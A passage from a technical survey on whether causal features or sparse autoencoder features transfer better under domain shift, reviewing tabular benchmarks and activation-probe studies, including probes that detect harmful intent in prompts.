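where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $Z$. A new domain may change how common each value of the causes is, or how the outcome affects other variables, but it leaves this equation and the noise alone. The prediction $f(Z)$ then has the same squared error in every domain, namely the variance of the noise. A predictor that also uses other features may do better in some domains, but it has no such protection if those features change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, summarise the resulting guarantee, which for squared error is

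$$f=\arg\min_{g}\;\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big].$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all domains that differ from the source only through interventions of any size on the features $X$. The causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error across these domains.

The guarantee holds only if the recorded features include all the direct causes and the mechanism that produces the label is the same in the target. Under those conditions, the probability of the label given its causes stays the same, but a classifier's accuracy can still fall if the target has more borderline cases.

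The actual target may be much milder than the worst case, and then dropping the effects of the label wastes information. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with two causes and two symptoms of a disease:

$$Y=X_1+X_2+\text{noise},\qquad X_3=Y+\text{noise},\qquad X_4=Y+\text{noise}.$$

Every noise term has variance 1, and so does each cause. In the target, both causes are higher by $t$ on average, and the first symptom, $X_3$, also reads higher by $t$ for the same severity of disease. The second symptom, $X_4$, keeps its relation to the disease. Predictors trained on plentiful source data have these squared errors in the target:

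| Features used | Formula | No shift | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | $1/3+t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

A classifier that uses only the causes beats one that uses all the features once $t$ exceeds about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise. Adding the stable symptom to the causes lowers this threshold to about 1.2. The best feature set for a large shift therefore includes an effect of the label, as in the earlier partial-transportability example, and a developer who keeps only the causes loses half of the accuracy that was safely available.

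### Selecting features by their stability across domains

A developer who has data from several training domains but doesn't know the causes can select features for stability directly. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proposes a simple selector that keeps the features whose correlation with the label is stable across those domains. For example, suppose a blood test has a correlation of about 0.3 with illness at each of five hospitals, while the brand of scanner has a correlation of 0.6 at two of them and none at the others. A selector that uses only the pooled data may rank the scanner higher, but this one keeps the blood test and drops the scanner.

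A feature's correlation with the outcome can change between domains even when the relation between them is stable. If an outcome equals a cause plus noise of variance 1, their correlation is 0.95 where the cause has a variance of 9 and 0.45 where it has a variance of 0.25. The selector might drop this cause although its mechanism never changed. It would also keep $X_3$, the feature that harms transfer, because adding a constant to every reading of $X_3$ doesn't change its correlation with the outcome within a domain. That correlation is 0.87 in both source and target.

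Invariant causal prediction (ICP), an older method, tests whole sets of features instead of single ones. A set passes if its relation to the label is the same in every source domain, and the method returns the features that belong to every passing set. Under suitable assumptions, each of these is a cause of the label. But if the source domains hardly differ, most sets pass and few features belong to all of them. In the example by Kostin and colleagues, if two source hospitals differ only in the average of $X_1$, every set that contains $X_1$ passes, so ICP returns $X_1$ alone. $X_1$ is a cause, but a predictor that uses only $X_1$ cannot account for the rise in $X_2$ in the target. Its squared error there is $2+t^2$, which is higher than the error from using all four features at every size of shift.

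### Sixteen tabular tasks

Nastl and Hardt ran the largest direct comparison of causal features with all the features. They used 16 classification tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets with natural domain shifts. Each task has at least one domain for training and another for testing.

They sorted the features by hand, with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the reverse is hard to argue. The arguably causal features include all of these, plus any that might also be affected by the label or that only plausibly affect it. A feature counted as anti-causal if the label almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue. The causal sets are often tiny:

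| Task | Domains differ in | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For income, the four causal features are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are only arguably causal, because people with money can more easily pay for college or choose how much to work. Enrolment in Medicaid, the US health insurance for people with low incomes, is anti-causal. Marital status belongs to none of these groups.

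Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model on each set of features, or 23 where the task had enough training domains for methods that need several. These included boosted decision trees, neural networks designed for tabular data, and causal training methods such as invariant risk minimisation. They tried 50 settings of each kind and kept the one with the best ID validation accuracy, training about 42,000 models for the main results.

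All the features had the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. The qualification matters, because it means that some of the wins may be ties. The published plots for income and diabetes show how much the stakes vary:

| Task | Range of the ID accuracy axis | Range of the OOD accuracy axis |
|---|---|---|
| Income | about 70% to 80% | about 60% to 80% |
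| Diabetes | about 87.2% to 87.8% | about 82.5% to 83.5% |

These are the ranges of the plots, not the scores of particular models. On diabetes, the choice of features could have changed OOD accuracy by at most a little more than a percentage point, but on income it could have made a large difference.

The arguably causal features also matched or beat the strictly causal ones in every task. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone. Such a model can look robust, as it did in predicting death in hospital, where accuracy dropped less with the causal features than with all the features, but only because the models with causal features predicted the more common label. In 7 tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the features.

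Most surprisingly, adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved OOD accuracy in all five tasks that had anti-causal features. Models trained on the anti-causal features alone did no better in the source domain than always giving the same answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the target domain. A feature that transfers badly by itself can still help in combination with others, so testing features one at a time may discard useful ones.

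Automating the causal approach did not improve it. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, none of the five causal training methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer causes from patterns of dependence in the data, mostly found nothing. ICP found causes in one of six tasks. Of two classic algorithms, PC found causes in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one of 14. Some of the results were implausible. Both PC and FCI identified high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt class it as an effect. Another algorithm, run on a sample of 1,000 people, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

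Nastl and Hardt also tested other selections of features. They removed causal features one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. A few subsets beat the full set of features, but only in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil at a new school will solve a problem at the first attempt. All of these subsets lacked the column that records the skill being tested, such as rounding. This skill clearly affects whether a pupil succeeds, so the one feature worth dropping was a cause. The mix of skills differs greatly between the schools, so dropping the column may have helped because the models had seen few examples of the skills common at the new school. Nastl and Hardt leave the question open.

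The comparison uses the result from whichever kind of model does best on the test data, which is a form of oracle selection. But it does this for every set of features, so the selection is unlikely to explain a result this consistent.

### Why might the theory not apply?

Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but doubt that its conditions hold. The recorded causes may be incomplete, and causal relations may differ between domains. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, for instance, but much less so in California. Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using all the features works well. If the domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the others. The developer's task is then to approximate that classifier as closely as possible, and more features usually help.

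*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) argues in reply that the supposedly causal features were often unstable. Its evidence is Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift for three tasks with the largest gaps between models using causal features and models using all features. Place of birth and race changed considerably in their relation to the label between domains in the income task, as did age and difficulties with vision or thinking in the public health insurance task. For many non-causal features, this relation changed little or not at all. A model with all the features could therefore rely on stable ones that the causal model lacked.

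Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or unrecorded variables affected both the features and the label. A third possibility is that a single feature's relation to the label changes when other features do, as with the backgrounds in the cow and camel photos. If people born abroad are mostly engineers in one region and mostly farm workers in another, place of birth will predict income differently in the two regions, even if the same mechanism sets incomes in both.

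The reply also has a synthetic experiment, which generates data from

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The paper calls $x$ the causal feature and $\mathbf r$ the non-causal ones. The training data had $s=1$. Linear regression on all the features beat regression on $x$ alone when the test data also had $s=1$, but did worse when the test data had $s=-1$, which reverses the relation between $\mathbf r$ and the outcome.

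How large must the change be? Suppose that $x$ and $\mathbf r$ are independent with mean zero, and let $v$ be the variance of $\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r$. With plentiful training data, the squared errors in the test domain are

$$\text{only }x:\;1+s^2v,\qquad\qquad \text{all features}:\;1+(1-s)^2v .$$

The two errors are equal at $s=1/2$, so dropping $\mathbf r$ reduces the error only if the relation between $\mathbf r$ and the outcome loses more than half its strength. At $s=0.7$, with $v=1$, the relation has lost 30% of its strength, but the error is still lower with all the features (1.09) than without $\mathbf r$ (1.49).

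The experiment supports choosing stable features more than causal ones. In the equation as written, $\mathbf r$ helps to produce $y$, so it is a cause whose effect changes, and $x$ has an advantage only because it is stable. This fits the reply's broader point that feature selection involves more than keeping causes. But the experiment gives developers no reason to prefer the causal selections in the 16 tasks, where those selections still did no better.

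Causal knowledge would plausibly have helped in some cases. Nastl and Hardt mention a model for deciding which pneumonia patients can safely stay at home. Among hospital patients, those with a history of asthma died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learns this low risk could send asthma patients home, where they would not get that care. The shift here is a change in treatment, which strongly affects the outcome. Few of the tabular tasks have a shift as drastic or as well understood.

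### Features that stand in for hidden causes

A feature may improve transfer without being a cause or an effect of the label. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes the success of larger feature sets to hidden confounding shift, which is a change between domains in the distribution of an unrecorded variable that influences both the features and the label. Features that carry information about this variable can partly substitute for it.

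A non-causal feature can reduce error more in the target than in the source. Let $Y=X+U+\text{noise}$, where $X$ is a recorded cause and $U$ is a hidden one, independent of $X$. A third variable, $W=U+\text{noise}$, is a noisy measurement of $U$ and has no influence on $Y$. $X$, $U$ and the two independent noise terms each have variance 1, and the mean of $U$ is $t$ higher in the target than in the source. A least-squares predictor fitted on the source has an expected squared error in the target of $2+t^2$ if it uses $X$ alone, and $1.5+t^2/4$ if it uses $X$ and $W$. With $t=2$, these are 6 and 2.5, so adding $W$ reduces the error by 3.5 in the target, compared with 0.5 in the source.

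Nastl and Hardt found features that could play this role by removing non-causal features one at a time. OOD accuracy fell significantly when they removed marital status or employer-provided insurance from the income task, the US state from the hypertension task, or the hospital from the sepsis task. The hospital is an obvious domain-encoding feature, but the domains in the sepsis task differ in how long patients stayed in intensive care. The hospital was therefore useful because its relation to sepsis could persist across domains.

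The work behind *When Shift Happens* expresses the idea with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $\phi(X)$ be the representation that a model computes from the features, $\hat Y$ its prediction and $E$ the domain. Under hidden confounding shift, according to the paper, the terms that measure the different shifts cancel, which leaves

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\phi(X);Y\mid E)-I(\phi(X);Y\mid \hat Y).$$

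The first term on the right is the information the representation carries about the label within a domain. The second is the part of that information that the final prediction does not use. Adding an informative feature increases the first term, even if the feature also makes the domains easier to tell apart. In many of the paper's real datasets, the sum of the shift terms was close to zero.

Slides for this work at the 2026 ICLR conference, *When Shifts Happen*, by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, compare the three feature sets for five training methods. MLP is an ordinary neural network, and VREx is a causal method that penalises differences in loss between domains:

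| Method | OOD, causal | OOD, arguably causal | OOD, all | ID, arguably causal | ID, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 | 84.84 | 85.22 |
| MLP | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 | 81.93 | 83.64 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 | 83.76 | 78.40 |
| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 | 68.22 | 71.17 |
| VREx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 | 62.32 | 59.74 |

For three of the neural methods, OOD accuracy was 0.5 to 1.2 points higher with the arguably causal features than with all the features. This is the best result for a causal selection in any of these comparisons, but it is weak evidence. The table has no error bars, and the slides do not list the datasets that were averaged. For group DRO, using all the features also lowered ID accuracy by more than five points, which suggests that training went badly rather than that the extra features failed to transfer. The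 strictly causal features came last in every row, and XGBoost with all the features had the highest OOD accuracy.

Boosting's lead is consistent with a separate paper by some of the same authors. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) argues that boosted models handle hidden confounding shifts better than methods designed for domain shift. If that is right, a developer with tabular data may gain more by changing the model than by removing columns.

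### What an estimated selection costs without any shift

Feature selection can lower accuracy even without distribution shift. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 3,450 synthetic regression tasks, in which the same causal graph governs the training and test data. The results show how much accuracy a selector loses by choosing imperfectly, but without a shift they cannot show whether causal features transfer better.

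The Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Under standard assumptions, it is the smallest set of features that contains all the table's information about the outcome. Unlike a set of causes, it includes informative symptoms, so it avoids the main loss in the disease example.

With unlimited data, the boundary and the full table would predict equally well, but with a finite sample the useless columns add noise. For ordinary linear regression with $p$ features, $n$ training examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, Wan and colleagues give the expected extra error as

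$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1},$$

provided that the $p$ features include the whole boundary. Suppose that 20 of 200 features belong to it and that there are 1,000 examples. The extra error is 2% of the noise variance with the boundary and 25% with all the features. With 800 features, it rises to 402%. In Nastl and Hardt's income task, by contrast, there are 23 features and almost a million training examples, so removing useless columns could hardly have improved anything in this way.

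The simulated tasks had 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 examples each. When the researchers supplied the true boundary, the median reduction in error depended greatly on the kind of model:

| Model | Median reduction in error with the true boundary |
|---|---|
| Ridge (linear, shrinks all weights) | 35% |
| MLP | 24% |
| TabICL (pretrained on synthetic tables) | 18% |
| TabPFN (pretrained on synthetic tables) | 12% |
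| XGBoost | 4% |
| LASSO (linear, sets many weights to zero) | 2% |

LASSO and XGBoost gain little from a separate feature selector because they already select features while they train. Without a distribution shift, even a perfect selector would improve their performance little.

Real selectors have to estimate the boundary from the data. Wan and colleagues tried three algorithms and compared each resulting model with one trained on all the features. The next table shows how often the estimated boundary won for the two faster algorithms:

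| Model | Grow-Shrink, 100 features | Grow-Shrink, 200 features | HITON-MB, 100 features | HITON-MB, 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 35.4% | 98.9% | 1.7% | 58.0% |
| TabPFN | 39.1% | 37.4% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| XGBoost | 43.8% | 77.9% | 8.3% | 55.8% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that estimated boundaries rarely beat using all the features. This is fair overall, because an estimated boundary did better on more than half of the tasks in only 7 of 39 combinations of algorithm, model and number of features. Grow-Shrink with ridge at 200 features is a clear exception. The third algorithm, GES, finished only 9.4% of the tasks with 80 features within the computing budget, and none with 100. No algorithm ran on more than 200 features, where the true boundary would have helped most.

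The estimates did badly mainly because they left out boundary features. At 200 features, 82% of the features that HITON-MB selected were correct, but it found only 49% of the boundary. Missing a needed feature did more harm than adding a useless one for every model and number of features reported. In linear regression with $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, a useless feature adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error, which shrinks as data accumulate. A missing feature adds the variance of whatever part of its contribution the other features can't supply, and more data do not reduce this. If that variance is $0.1\sigma^2$, then with 1,000 examples, leaving out the feature adds about as much error as keeping 100 useless ones.

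Under a shift, an extra feature may be harmful instead of merely useless. But dropping features still loses any useful information they carry, so causal selection helps only if it prevents more errors than it causes. In the disease example, it did so only when the shift exceeded a certain size.

### Choosing among candidates with a few target labels

The best feature set depends on the size of the shift, so a few labelled examples from the target can be very valuable. Kostin and colleagues study how much such examples help in linear regression. A developer uses causal knowledge to list candidate feature sets, for example one with a symptom that may have changed and one without it. The developer then trains a predictor on the source data for each candidate and uses the target labels to choose between them.

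Their procedure splits the labelled target examples in half. It trains a predictor on the first half alone and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that predictor's. This prevents a bad source model from making the result worse than ignoring the source altogether. The procedure then uses the second half to combine the remaining candidates into a weighted predictor. It discards the candidates that are far from this combination and repeats this until the list stops changing.

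Let $\Delta$ be the gap in target error between the best candidate and the others, $M$ the number of candidates and $n$ the number of labelled target examples. Ignoring constants, the procedure can exploit the best candidate if

$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\ln M}{n}.$$

This also requires plenty of source data and at least one candidate that does nearly as well on the target as any linear predictor. The number of target examples needed grows slightly faster than the number of features.

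Suppose there are 10 features, 16 candidates and 50 labelled target examples, and the noise variance is 1. The required gap is $(\ln 16)/50$, or about 0.055. If the best candidate has a squared error of 1.00 and all the others have at least 1.10, the gap of 0.10 is large enough. A predictor trained only on the 50 target examples would have an error of about $1+10/50=1.20$, so the causal candidates help. If several others have an error of 1.02, distinguishing them from the best would take about 139 examples, but picking one of them by mistake adds only 0.02 to the error. A clear gap between the good candidates and the bad ones matters most, even if the good ones are hard to tell apart.

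A simpler alternative rule is to choose the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples. This rule's general guarantee requires a gap of about $\sqrt{\ln M/n}$, which is 0.24 here. This comparison is only between guarantees, and the simpler rule may do better in practice.

Kostin and colleagues prove that, with two candidates and far fewer than $1/\Delta$ target examples, any algorithm will in some cases lose an amount comparable to $\Delta$. It remains an open question whether the factor $\ln M$ is also unavoidable for longer lists of candidates.

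In simulations of the disease example, the procedure used all four features when the shift was small and switched to the causes and the stable symptom when it was large. At medium shifts, with only four labelled examples, its error was higher than that of the stable set, and the gap was wider when there were more candidate sets. Causal knowledge helps here by shortening the list of candidates, but it is not always available. On data about the activity of ten genes, ICP accepted no feature set, so the candidates were all 512 subsets of the nine genes used as features. By the same formula, 512 candidates require about 2.25 times as many labelled examples as 16 do.

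## Do sparse autoencoder features transfer better than plain linear probes?

The activations inside a language model are unlabelled, and each one usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites these activations as a sum of features that people can often describe, such as "mentions of living rooms". A classifier that uses a few of these features might transfer better than a linear probe, which uses all the activations.

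### From activations to a classifier

An SAE is a small network that learns to reproduce a language model's activations from a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Let $a$ be the activations of one layer at one token, which is a word or part of a word. A common version of the SAE computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_e\,a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d\,z+b_d ,$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that this feature contributes to the activations. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

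$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Other versions enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest features, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every feature below a threshold to zero.

This training uses a lot of text but no labels. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained an SAE on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o over 136 billion tokens. The SAE has about 512,000 features, 64 of which are active on each token. Few developers could afford training on this scale, so most of the tests below use Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 models.

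Labels come in when a developer builds a classifier. The usual procedure, as in Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, runs the language model on each training text and computes the SAE features at the last token. For each feature, it then takes the difference between the two classes' average strengths,

$$d_i=\big|\,\bar z_i^{\,+}-\bar z_i^{\,-}\big| ,$$

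keeps the $k$ features with the largest differences, and fits a logistic regression on them. With $k=1$, the classifier is a single feature with a cut-off.

The rule is quick but crude. Suppose one feature has a strength of 10 in 30% of positive texts and 10% of negative ones, and is zero otherwise, while another has a strength of 1 in every positive text and 0 in every negative one. The differences in mean strength are 2 and 1, so the rule selects the first feature, even though that feature classifies only 60% of a balanced dataset correctly and the second classifies all of it correctly. More importantly for transfer, the rule uses only source data, so it may well select a spurious feature.

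### Why a few features might transfer better

In a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) write that, before testing, they expected a harmful request to be recognisable from a few simple concepts, such as danger or violence, and a good SAE to have a feature for each. A classifier limited to these features could learn little else. A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 activations fits 4,096 weights, so it can add up many weak patterns peculiar to the training texts, as in the earlier example with 10,000 nuisance features.

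SAE features may also transfer worse than plain linear probes. If an SAE spreads a concept over dozens of features, a classifier that uses only five of them misses most of the concept, and in the tabular simulations, leaving out a needed feature usually did more harm than keeping a useless one. An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes on the reconstructed activations did slightly worse than probes on the originals, so some of the relevant information is missing from the features.

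### Sparse classifiers on shifted data

Smith and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model. The task was to tell whether a user's prompt has harmful intent, even if it contains a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's safety training. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from Alpaca. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless by changing what the user wants, for example to only a count of the words in the request.

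The OOD set had 3,850 examples from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless transformations, such as asking for synonyms. The linear probe was almost perfect even on this set. The best classifiers with a single SAE feature came close in some cases but never matched it. With five or more features, SAE classifiers were almost perfect on source data but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of the prediction. Selecting features by the difference in means gave similar results to using a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

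The linear probe made almost no errors in this test, so SAE features could match it or do worse, but could hardly do better. The researchers had also used SAE features to find and remove some spurious differences between their two source collections, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Both points limit what one can conclude from a small gap, but neither explains why the SAE classifiers deteriorated more under the shift.

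Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 binary datasets to test a wider range of tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest validation AUROC and measured its test AUROC. They did this once with five ordinary methods on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B (logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network), and once with SAE classifiers added.

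With the longer list, the rule picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Adding classifiers to the list can lower test AUROC because validation scores partly reflect luck, so the rule can pick a worse classifier. SAE classifiers also gave no meaningful improvement with few training examples or unequal classes, though the rule picked them for up to 40 datasets in each of those settings. With randomly flipped labels, where validation scores are unreliable, SAE classifiers were compared directly with logistic regression and again showed no advantage.

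All of those tests were in-distribution. The researchers also tested on shifted versions of eight datasets, with 300 examples each. Two were harder tests of grammar and logical entailment, three changed the language of the text, and three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Validation data from the original distribution would be a poor guide to performance on the shifted data, so they compared logistic regression on the activations with logistic regression on the features of one SAE. The SAE classifier often transferred worse and had no overall advantage.

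One of these tasks shows how a feature with a sensible description can fail. The classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in their French translations. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. It was a feature for the English phrase, but nothing in its description indicated this limit.

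### Good features that the source data do not identify

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr et al., 2025) studies a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered. In SQuAD, the main training set, a question is answerable if a short passage contains the answer. The target datasets were similar questions from another collection (IDK), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), equations that may contain an undefined variable, and questions about the age of someone who may or may not be a celebrity. The evidence that a question is answerable differs greatly between these datasets. For example, a model can answer "$n/v$" if it knows both values, and can give Gerard Butler's age if it knows who he is.

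The researchers trained on 2,000 SQuAD examples and picked individual features of Gemma 2 by their accuracy in cross-validation. On held-out SQuAD questions, the best features reached about 80% and linear probes about 90%. Results on the other datasets varied for both:

| Target dataset | Top SAE features | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Several did well | Did well |
| IDK | A few matched the linear probe | Matched by the best SAE features |
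| Celebrities | A few did fairly well | Did badly |
| BoolQ | Did badly | Varied with the training sample |

These results are for layer 31. At layer 20, the linear probe and all but one of the top SAE features failed on the celebrity questions, and results on the equations were considerably worse than at layer 31.

The celebrity result is the best one for SAEs in this comparison, but it partly reflects oracle selection. A developer has to choose one feature before seeing target labels, whereas the plots show several features and readers notice the best one. Suppose ten features have target accuracies averaging 65%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the ten will reach about 80% on average, compared with 65% for a feature chosen in advance. The three features with the highest accuracy on SQuAD did transfer better than the rest, but the paper's further tests did not confirm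 this pattern beyond the single best feature.

When they selected features on each dataset separately, they found a single feature for each that exceeded 80% accuracy. The SAE therefore did contain useful features for the celebrity and yes-or-no questions, but they were not the ones selected on SQuAD. Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single feature on the other datasets. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made transfer considerably worse. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair questions with the wrong passages, so a classifier could succeed by detecting a mismatch of topic.

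Linear probes were also unreliable. When Heindrich and colleagues fitted them on ten random samples of training data, the resulting weights pointed in very similar directions and in-domain accuracy was high, but OOD accuracy varied strongly from sample to sample. This is the underspecification described earlier, and it occurs even in a very simple classifier. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways had little effect on either kind of classifier, so robustness to small changes in wording did not indicate that a classifier would transfer to a new kind of question.

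### Reading the whole text or only its last token

Some published comparisons favour SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen et al., 2025) reported that SAE features beat probes on raw activations and transferred from one language to another. Its method differs from the usual one. It sums each feature's strength over all tokens in a text, records only whether the sum exceeds 1, and fits a logistic regression to the resulting zeros and ones, without first selecting a few features.

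The main test of transfer was detecting toxic comments. The table shows F1 scores for classifiers on SAE features of Gemma 2 9B IT. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most toxic comments and flags few harmless ones. The last column gives the overlap between the 20 most important features for English and the 20 most important for the other language, from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared).

| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Overlap of top features |
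|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.903 | 0.263 |
| Spanish | 0.928 | 0.792 | 0.207 |
| German | 0.941 | 0.722 | 0.093 |
| Chinese | 0.858 | 0.599 | 0.086 |

A classifier trained on English comments works fairly well on Russian and poorly on Chinese. The overlap in important features ranks the four languages in the same order as the transfer scores, and this holds for the base model too. But the overlap can't be used to predict transfer in advance, because finding the important features for Chinese requires labelled Chinese comments.

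The evidence that SAE features have an advantage over linear probes is mixed. Large losses don't rule out an advantage, since the probes could lose more. In a comparison that varied the amount of training data, the SAE classifiers scored 0.85 to 0.90 and the probes 0.80 to 0.85. A more detailed table gives twelve comparisons, covering two models, three layers, and comments in the original language or in English translation. The SAE features scored higher in seven and lower in four, with an average lead of less than 0.001. The paper also notes that the SAE results vary more than the probe results, and it leaves tests under other domain shifts to future work.

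The baseline was also weak, because the probes used only the last token's activations, whereas the SAE features came from the whole text. If a comment's only insult comes near the beginning, the last token's activations may not preserve it. On in-distribution data, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets when the SAE classifiers used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value over the whole text.

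They then gave the ordinary methods access to the whole text too, with a probe that learns which tokens to weight most. If $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe's score is

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}} ,$$

where training adjusts the lists of weights $q$ and $v$. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE classifiers won on 8.7% of datasets. More than half of their apparent wins had thus come from reading more of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no significant benefit from reducing features to zeros and ones, though they did not repeat Gallifant and colleagues' cross-lingual test.

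The same question arises for the positive result on GPT-4o. Tillman and Mossing detected harassment and violence in passages that OpenAI's experts had labelled by hand, and tested shifts between English and other languages and between conversations and other text. They found that probes on SAE features, using each feature's highest value over all tokens, beat probes on raw activations. The raw-activation probes used either the last token or each activation's highest value. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that taking the highest value works poorly for raw activations, probably because a single raw activation has no meaning of its own, so its highest value is uninformative.

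SAE features were also only Tillman and Mossing's second choice. They got better results by adding a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and fitting a plain linear probe on the activations that followed. They recommend this method when a developer has enough compute to run the model again on each passage, because it generalises well and needs only a modest amount of training data. Otherwise, they recommend SAE features.

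### Would better SAEs change the result?

SAEs have improved since the first ones for language models in 2023, and some of the failures may be specific to particular versions. Smith and colleagues suspected that the published SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they continued the training on the chat model's replies. This clearly improved the classifiers for harmful intent, but they still did worse than the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published up to December 2024 and found that newer designs did slightly better on ordinary test data, but the trend was not statistically significant.

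In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied compositional shifts, where the target data combine familiar concepts in new ways. They argue that linear probes should fail under these shifts too if a model represents more concepts than it has activations.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a layer has two activations but represents three concepts, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and a probe has to detect the first concept. Source texts contain either concepts 1 and 2, with activations $(1,1)$, or concepts 2 and 3, with activations $(-1,0)$. The probe with the widest margin labels a text positive if $2a_1+a_2>0.5$, which classifies every source text correctly. A target text with concepts 1 and 3 has activations $(0,-1)$, so $2a_1+a_2=-1$ and the probe misses concept 1.

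A method that is given the three directions can do better. If at most two concepts are present, in positive amounts, only concepts 1 and 3 can produce $(0,-1)$. Finding the few directions that explain an input is called sparse coding. An SAE's encoder approximates this in a single step, while the classical method solves the problem separately for each input.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true directions. Given these directions, classical sparse coding reached an OOD accuracy of about 97%. When it had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it learned the directions badly and was less accurate than the probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

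The researchers then kept the directions that an SAE had learned and replaced its encoder with the classical method. This hardly helped, because many of the directions were substantially wrong. On this evidence, a better encoder alone would not make SAE classifiers transfer. A classifier with access to the true concepts did transfer almost perfectly, which supports part of the original hypothesis. However, the label in these data depends on a single concept by construction, and harmful intent may not depend on just one.

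They also ran the methods on real text, with eight classification datasets for Gemma 2 2B:

| Classifier | Average accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| Classical sparse coding with learned directions | 95.79% |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 95.62% |
| TopK SAE | 94.63% |

On a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, the SAE and the linear probe tied at 92.21%, and sparse coding reached 92.38%. These are all in-distribution results, because no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts. They show that sparse coding is workable at this scale, but no one has tested whether its advantage under shift carries over to real language models.

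### Removing spurious features by judgement

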